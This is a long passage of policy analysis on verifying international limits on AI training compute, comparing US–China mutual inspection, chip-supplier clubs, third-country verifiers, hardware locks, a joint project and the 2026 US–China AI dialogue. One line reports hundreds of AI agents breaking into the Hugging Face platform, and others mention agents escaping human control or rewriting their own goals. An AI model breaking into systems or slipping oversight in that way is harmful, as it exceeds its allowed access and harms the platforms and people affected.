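Emery-Xu and colleagues object that the IAEA treats states inside the nuclear club differently from those outside it. An AI agency that copied it faithfully would inspect every country except the two that matter most. They concede that a stricter agency is more plausible while companies do most AI research. A government might welcome an outside monitor of its companies, because other governments would believe the monitor's reports more readily than its own. However, they don't expect governments to leave the technology to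 companies for long. The OPCW's inspections of chemical plants support the view that governments might accept monitoring of companies. The great powers let international inspectors into private industry, although they no longer valued chemical weapons much.

### Mutual inspection by the United States and China

The United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China has about 15 per cent, according to 2025 Epoch AI data cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). The two governments could inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty, without having to agree on an agency's staff, budget or voting rules. If one refused an inspection, the other could refuse one in return.

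Their unequal positions complicate the bargain. Gomes's figures imply an American lead of five to one, while 80,000 Hours puts it at roughly sixteen to one. The two estimates may not measure the same things, but on either one an equal limit would require the United States to give up more. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect verified limits to be easiest to agree before any country pulls far ahead, since it is hard to find a concession large enough to compensate a country for losing a big lead.

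They also list five things that governments should ask about any verification scheme:

- How soon would it reveal a violation?
- How soon could the violator gain a decisive advantage?
- Could other states stop the violator in that time?
- How would the great powers stand if the scheme collapsed?
- How could governments get there from the present situation?

Mutual inspection does fairly well on the fourth question because each country keeps its own data centres. It does badly on the first three if inspectors visit only occasionally, because the largest sites can complete a big training run in days.

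The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is meant to halt progress, possibly for decades, towards AI that is much more capable than people at every mental task. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification, and each of the two powers could also check compliance independently. Scher and colleagues keep the Council small because an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer governments have to approve each change.

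This arrangement combines pooling between two governments with limited delegation to the technical body. The founders would not have to rely on that body's findings, so if it made mistakes, both would still have other sources of information.

Scher and colleagues included other countries because they doubt that a two-state agreement would last. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, the next closest competitor would probably need a couple of years. That might be enough time for a temporary pause to test safety methods, but not for a halt meant to last decades. Their draft therefore aims for global membership. It offers other states security and access to AI infrastructure, and threatens sanctions against those that refuse to join.

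### A suppliers' club, or no agreement at all

A club of chip suppliers could restrict other countries without their consent. In this approach, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call "NPT+", a few states keep the technology, agree on norms for using it, and withhold its most dangerous inputs from everyone else. In return, they offer the excluded states some of the benefits, such as remote access to AI models. The club needs little intrusive inspection, because tracking goods between countries is easier than watching what happens inside them. Cheating by an outsider also matters less, because the tenth country to acquire a weapon changes the balance of power much less than the first.

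Such clubs can manage without a strong central agency. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 states exchange information and control exports of weapons and related goods without a treaty. Emery-Xu and colleagues say it is generally regarded as very successful, but they also use it to show how clubs weaken, since it replaced a stricter Western system after the Cold War, when the threat had faded and exporters wanted sales.

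Smuggling is another weakness. Gomes reports that American prosecutors broke up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, or a sixth of the number needed for the 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations in the earlier example. A registry that tracked each chip after its sale would make smuggling harder, but buyers' governments would have to help maintain it.

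A suppliers' club also leaves its members free to compete. Emery-Xu and colleagues think such a club could be enough if the risks of AI level off. The United States and the Soviet Union could limit their warheads once each was able to survive an attack and retaliate, because another warhead then added little. But if a more capable AI model always brings a large advantage, members will keep taking risks to build it, and the club will only reduce the number of competitors.

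ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions whether the United States needs an agreement with China at all. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, their Chinese competitors would wait about six months longer to learn from it. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

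Scher and colleagues' estimate of six months assumes that the nearest Chinese company keeps advancing after the Americans stop. ChinaTalk gives a good reason to expect that company to slow down, though nobody has observed what would happen. This argument is about whether the United States could keep its lead. Either way, an American government worried about what a Chinese laboratory might build would have no way to check.

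### Third countries as verifiers

Countries on good terms with both powers might do the checking. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that AI systems are so hard to explain that oversight has come to depend on audits and certificates, which gives influence to auditors and certifiers. When the great powers cannot verify each other's claims, middle powers with technical skills and ties to both can mediate and certify. Tran calls these countries "technological swing states" and studies South Korea, Singapore and India.

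Tran writes about AI governance in general, but the idea also suits data centres. A Chinese government that feared espionage might prefer a Singaporean inspector at its sites to an American one. Governments could also arrange such inspections by contract instead of founding an organisation.

However, the qualities that make a swing state acceptable as an inspector could also make it a poor one. Tran finds that these countries gain by delaying commitments, aligning selectively and keeping access to both sides. An inspector sometimes has to accuse one side, and a country that depends on both for chips and trade has reason to delay doing so.

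A panel of three countries would be slightly more likely than a single country to report a violation. If each country would report a violation it had found 70 per cent of the time, and the three decided independently, a majority would report it 78 per cent of the time. The improvement would be smaller if the accused power could put pressure on all three at once. A panel with common rules, shared equipment and a permanent staff would also itself be a small multilateral body.

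### Hardware and cryptographic checks

If the equipment could prove compliance, nobody would have to trust an inspector's judgement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine controls inside chips with chip tracking and limits on production and export. Chips could cap the number of operations they perform, stop working without a renewed licence, or work only in fixed groups too small for large training runs.

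Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss a version in which a large run could start only if several governments supplied a digital key. The authority each government gave up would depend on how many keys were required. If both the United States and China had to supply one, each would have a veto, as in the Security Council. If any three of five governments could approve a run, either power could lose the vote. The decision would still be political under both arrangements. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States and China would rather hold keys to a third party's computers than give each other keys to their own.

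The equipment also creates a problem of trust. A rival has to examine it closely to be sure it works as promised, but could use what it learns to interfere with the equipment. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave open whether anyone can solve this problem.

Someone would also have to set the limit, which chips cannot do. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts revise it regularly, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Gomes adds that hardware alone does not hold anyone accountable, and pairs it with an international institution that would do work similar to the IAEA's. On both accounts, better equipment would mean fewer inspectors, but an authority would still have to set rules and interpret results.

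Ansari found that most of the equipment is not ready yet. In a blog post, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), a self-described non-expert writing as David (in Somerville) notes that a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The new tools would let the data centres restart.

### Joint development or monopoly

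Governments could put the most advanced AI development in a single international project and forbid it elsewhere. Inspectors would then only have to check that nobody outside the project had gathered enough chips to attempt it, rather than work out which training runs in national data centres were permitted. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore expect a monopoly to need less invasive monitoring than verified limits. Some AI development could stay decentralised, as long as nobody could build the most powerful systems without the project.

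Rising costs might help. Belfield thought in 2024 that by 2030 the largest training run could use about 2 × 10²⁹ operations and five gigawatts of power, after hundreds of billions of dollars in total investment. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that if large projects keep gaining an advantage from their size, a joint project could get so far ahead that others would stop trying to catch up. A cap on everyone's development could instead keep rivals close together and encourage some to cheat.

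A monopoly is much more dangerous than mutual inspection if the arrangement collapses. Whoever seized the project could have the world's best AI, while its former partners would have given up their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose placing the data centres somewhere vulnerable, so that any major power could destroy them with a conventional attack. The planners of 1946 tried to reduce the same danger by spreading atomic plants among countries. Neither precaution protects members from a government that quietly gains control of the project's staff or copies its models before leaving.

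Belfield proposes a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies. He argues that it would be more legitimate and secure than projects led by a large technology company or a single state. Agreements with adversaries come only in its final phase, so until then it would be one side's project in a rivalry. It could reduce competition among allies, but China would have little reason to treat it as international oversight.

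### What decides between them

The number of countries an agreement must cover depends heavily on the limit it sets. The table uses the same assumptions about chips as the earlier example.

| Limit on a training run | Chips needed for 90 days | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | About 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 10²⁴ operations, above which Scher and colleagues would ban training | About 320 | 0.45 MW |
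| 10²² operations, above which they would require approval | About 3 | 4.5 kW |

The case for a body with many members grows stronger as the limit on computing gets lower. The United States and China could cover most of the relevant sites themselves if the limit were 10²⁶ operations, but not if it were 10²⁴. Gomes cites a 2024 study that found AI chips in public cloud data centres in 30 countries, and a university could own 320 chips. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, already used about four times as much computing as they would allow.

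The need for a multilateral body also depends on whether the rule binds companies or armed forces. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that national laws often exempt national security work, so a scheme built on national regulators could miss military projects. Inspecting those projects would be harder than counting warheads, because a cyber weapon works mainly when its target does not know about it, while a missile is just as dangerous after it has been counted. If the rule had to cover military sites, mutual inspection would have better precedents than a multilateral body, though none involved secrets so easily made useless by disclosure.

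An international body is most useful when countries outside the bargain need to believe its findings. If the United States and China only want to reassure each other, their own inspectors are enough. But if they want other governments to impose sanctions or give up their projects, those governments will ask who gathered the evidence. Those governments would learn much less from a guilty finding if they suspected a great power had dictated it, as the earlier calculation on credibility showed. A joint American and Chinese accusation against a third country might be no more persuasive, since both would gain by keeping new competitors out.

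Sometimes national technical means will be enough. If governments agreed to shut down all large data centres, they could use satellites to look for heat and power use at sites that were supposed to be idle. Checking what a working data centre does is much harder. Suppose satellites and spies had only a 20 per cent chance of detecting a forbidden run at a lawful site. Inspections that worked independently of them would need about a 59 per cent chance to raise the combined chance to the detection threshold of 0.67. The calculation is the same whether the inspectors work for a rival or an international agency. If national means are weak, a treaty needs inspections, but who should carry them out depends on the answers to the other three questions.

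### What a standing body would add to each task

| Task | What the United States and China could do themselves | What a standing body could add |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Register their own chips and audit each other | One registry that covers factories and buyers elsewhere |
| Locating sites | Share or compare intelligence | A right to visit suspicious sites in other member countries |
| Confirming what a site is running | Inspect each other's data centres | Findings that other countries are more likely to believe |
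| Judging a model's capabilities | Test their own models and exchange results | Common tests and regular revision of the limit |
| Responding to a breach | Retaliate, impose sanctions or withdraw | A procedure for hearing explanations |

The case for a standing body is strongest for counting chips. Two of the three companies that dominated advanced chip-making in 2023, TSMC and Samsung, are based in Taiwan and South Korea, and buyers are spread around the world. American and Chinese auditors would need help from several other governments to follow a chip from a factory in one country to a data centre in another. China would have little reason to trust a registry run by a suppliers' club of American allies. Any registry would also have to last as long as the chips, which suits a permanent staff. Taiwan's disputed status would be an obstacle, because an organisation open only to states might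 exclude the government responsible for the most important factories.

A standing body would add least to the search for hidden sites, because the great powers already have satellites and spies that no agency could match. It could use their tips to visit a site in a third country, as the IAEA did with American photographs of North Korea. It would then have the same problem as UNSCOM, which relied on intelligence from governments with aims of their own.

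Whether a multilateral body is needed to confirm what a site is running depends largely on who needs the confirmation. American and Chinese inspectors could check each other's data centres, and each government would probably trust its own people most. A multilateral agency's inspectors would be more useful to everyone else, and might be less likely to pass one side's secrets to the other, provided neither side had recruited them. The two powers could use both kinds of inspector, as Scher and colleagues propose, but every additional team that enters a site creates another opportunity for theft.

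To judge AI capabilities, governments would have to agree on what to measure. Two governments could negotiate this, but they would have to keep updating their agreement. A permanent technical staff could recommend changes on a schedule, and governments would make the final decision. The staff would need data that companies currently control. Maas and Villalobos report a similar objection to a scientific panel on digital technologies, that it would have much less access to data than climate scientists do.

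A multilateral agency could ask the United States or China for an explanation, record the answer and give governments a common account of the facts before they reacted. This would be most useful after an ambiguous signal, when one government might otherwise retaliate against a lawful training run. The agency could not punish either country, so governments would have to impose any sanctions. If training took only days, they might receive the agency's account after the model was finished.

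## Whether the United States and China would accept such a body

A chip registry or a data-centre inspectorate would need the consent of the United States and China, which together own most of the world's AI computing power. In 2026 the two governments agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of accidents. Neither commitment requires inspectors or an international staff.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

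President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the following week the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the first exchange took place shortly before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. After that visit each government published its own account, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The American text calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese text calls them the "AI Dialogue". The two accounts are otherwise almost the same. The governments would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again by November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

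Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government specified which incidents it would report. The Arabic-language news site Arab 48 (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had mentioned uncontrolled AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and cyberattacks by non-state groups. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggested that an agent breaking into websites in the other country might count. He added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The channel could provide some of the explanation that a standing body might give after an ambiguous event, but nobody independent would check it.

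Bessent described the plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences, as Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reported. The reported plans included no limits on training, no inspections and no role for a third party.

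Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI act autonomously in "major military actions". No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA. However, on the same day the two leaders and President Putin issued a written joint declaration that nobody can win a nuclear war, according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

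The Chinese account was more general, saying that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep the technology under human control, but it named no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers many more decisions but is much vaguer. The American government has not said whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

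On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would also establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In early December the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was still unclear. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

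### Positions on international regulation

Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after the Shenzhen meeting he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. He therefore seems to object more to global bodies and costly rules than to every agreement with China. His objection would rule out an agency run by all UN members, but might leave room for a small council in which the United States had a veto.

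China supports a larger role for the UN, and Xi has urged it to take the lead in regulating AI. So far the UN's AI bodies have little power. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reports each year on existing research, but it cannot prescribe policy, and its mandate excludes military AI. The Global Dialogue is a forum for governments, companies and others. Neither body can enter a data centre, demand a company's records or bind a government.

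Even so, the two countries disagreed at a UN dialogue on AI in July 2026. American officials argued that sweeping regulation would stifle new technology, while Chinese officials presented their country's cheap, open-source models as a public good, according to The Standard's *China's Xi to outline AI diplomacy vision at key Shanghai forum*.

China has also founded its own organisation. On 16 July representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be based there. Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent body that will promote cooperation and help make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and ten African countries, but not the United States.

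WAICO shows that China will accept a multilateral body for AI, but it is weak evidence that China would accept inspectors. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) does not list verification among WAICO's aims, and reports that Xi presented the organisation as an answer to the needs of developing countries. Such a body could bring China influence and goodwill without requiring it to open its data centres to inspectors.

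A country can support international governance of AI and still oppose slowing its development. At a forum in Hong Kong, senior Chinese advisers and academics rejected calls from the heads of the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI to slow the most advanced work. Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. The speakers do not represent the government, but their view is consistent with its promotion of AI throughout the economy.

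### How the conditions compare with earlier cases

The earlier cases suggest five conditions under which a great power is more likely to accept an international inspectorate.

| Condition | Earlier case | The United States and China in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A shared fear | Both superpowers wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons | Partly met |
| Little advantage from cheating | Nuclear powers had little need of chemical weapons | Not met |
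| Tolerable exposure of secrets | Managed access hid sensitive equipment at chemical plants | Not met for data centres |
| Control over the agent | Permanent members kept a veto over the response to IAEA findings | Cannot be judged |
| A use for third-party credibility | Iraq accepted UN inspectors but not American troops | Cannot be judged |

Both governments say they worry about losing control of AI. In June China's premier, Li Qiang, warned of serious consequences if governance failed to keep pace with the technology, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. Trump has said that super intelligence "may be too super". In a recent example, hundreds of agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

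In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons while continuing to compete with each other. A shared fear of criminals and of AI agents that escape human control might support similar cooperation on AI. But China promotes open-source models, which anyone can download, and this makes it harder to keep dangerous capabilities from others. In some respects, each government also fears the other's AI more than AI in general. Bessent, for example, described Chinese models as the source of AI-based attacks and American laboratories as the best defence.

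A government that believes AI will decide the rivalry sees a high payoff from cheating, and it will bargain on that belief even if the belief is wrong. Trump said on 20 November that "whoever wins SI wins". In the worked example on detection, raising the payoff for cheating from 5 to 8 made an agreement impossible even with perfect inspectors.

How much fear would overcome the hope of winning can be worked out with invented numbers. Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 points, losing it is worth nothing, and a disaster would cost each country 20. A verified agreement removes the danger and preserves the American lead, so it is worth 6 points to the United States and 3 to China. If a country expects to win with probability w, and disaster has probability d, racing is worth:

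(1 − d) × 10w − 20d

An American government that put its chance of winning at 80 per cent would prefer the agreement if it thought the risk of disaster was above about 7 per cent. A Chinese government that put its own chance at 50 per cent would prefer it if it thought the risk was above 8 per cent. If it put its chance at only 20 per cent, it would prefer the agreement even with no risk of disaster. The risk each government must see before it prefers an agreement therefore depends on how confident it is of winning, and both can be overconfident at once.

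In September Trump claimed that the United States led China in AI by at least a year and perhaps two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, whereas ChinaTalk estimated the lead at six to seven months. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said at a panel discussion there that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. As in 1946, the leading side has reason to keep its lead, and the other has reason to wait for a better bargain.

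The understanding on military AI has a similar weakness. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its enemies. If each human decision takes time, an army gains by leaving humans out. A rival could hardly tell from outside whether an officer had considered a machine's recommendation or merely approved it, so this promise is much harder to check than a count of chips.

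**Exposure of secrets.** After the September summit Trump rejected closer integration with China on AI, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Given these restrictions, the United States is unlikely to let Chinese officials inspect the computers that train its best models.

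An information barrier might reduce this objection, but the equipment for one is not ready, so neither government has had to decide whether such a barrier would be safe enough. Even the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would carry some risk, since a good test for a dangerous ability can help a developer build that ability.

**Control over the body.** China would have considerable influence over an organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai, so the United States would have good reason to doubt its neutrality. The United States could easily be outvoted in a UN body that decided by majority. An executive council limited to the two powers would protect both, but neither has said whether it would accept one or how much freedom it would allow the staff. The current dialogue doesn't show what they would accept, because it has no separate body for them to control.

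Both governments could benefit from independent findings. The United States alleges that Chinese models have been used in attacks, and other countries would have more reason to believe this if a neutral body confirmed it. China could use the same body to disprove a false charge. However, the 2026 agreements do not provide for outside investigators. The United States also controls chip exports under its own laws, which reduces its need for an international registry, although it still depends on other countries to stop smuggling.

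Mutual suspicion may matter more than the lack of an institution. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said the United States had sought the September talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that the United States would tighten its controls on Chinese AI. The new chip restrictions in November probably made that suspicion harder to dispel.

### What analysts think the two governments should do

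McGuire thought the September agreements might be close to the most the relationship could support. He still saw some value in dialogue, to help each government understand the risks and to build confidence. If Chinese hopes of catching up are the main obstacle, the United States could first restrict China's access to chips and then bargain from a larger lead. The example above gives this some support, since a China less confident of catching up would accept worse terms. But a larger lead would also make the United States more confident and so less willing to limit itself.

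In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. He instead recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would make its own AI safer for its own reasons while sharing information about threats and testing. He would accept some risk in sharing. If a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to use it.

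He does not ask either side to trust the other. Officials who discuss a danger in detail can often tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about it, even if they cannot confirm what those counterparts will do. Such discussions could correct the assumption that the other country is ignoring safety. They provide much weaker assurance than verification, though, because a government may understand a danger and still hide how much risk it is taking.

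Sheehan also opposes offering China more chips in return for safety measures, arguing that a half-hearted concession would achieve little. This conflicts with Belfield's plan to make access to chips a reward for meeting an agency's standards. The NPT gives Belfield some support, since it offers states peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for accepting inspections. Sheehan's objection is stronger for research and testing, where a reluctant partner can cooperate without real effort, than for a rule that inspectors can check by counting chips.

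Another option is to prepare verification before either government is willing to accept it, because Ansari, like Harack and colleagues, expects the main technical methods to take years. Sheehan concedes that parallel measures may not be enough and that governments would then have to adapt quickly. They could adapt quickly only if the verification equipment already existed and both sides had tested it.

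Some of this preparation would not need a treaty. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, proposed at the Hong Kong forum that the two countries align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which incidents they must report. Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. Those staff would answer to their own governments, so neither country would delegate anything to an international body.
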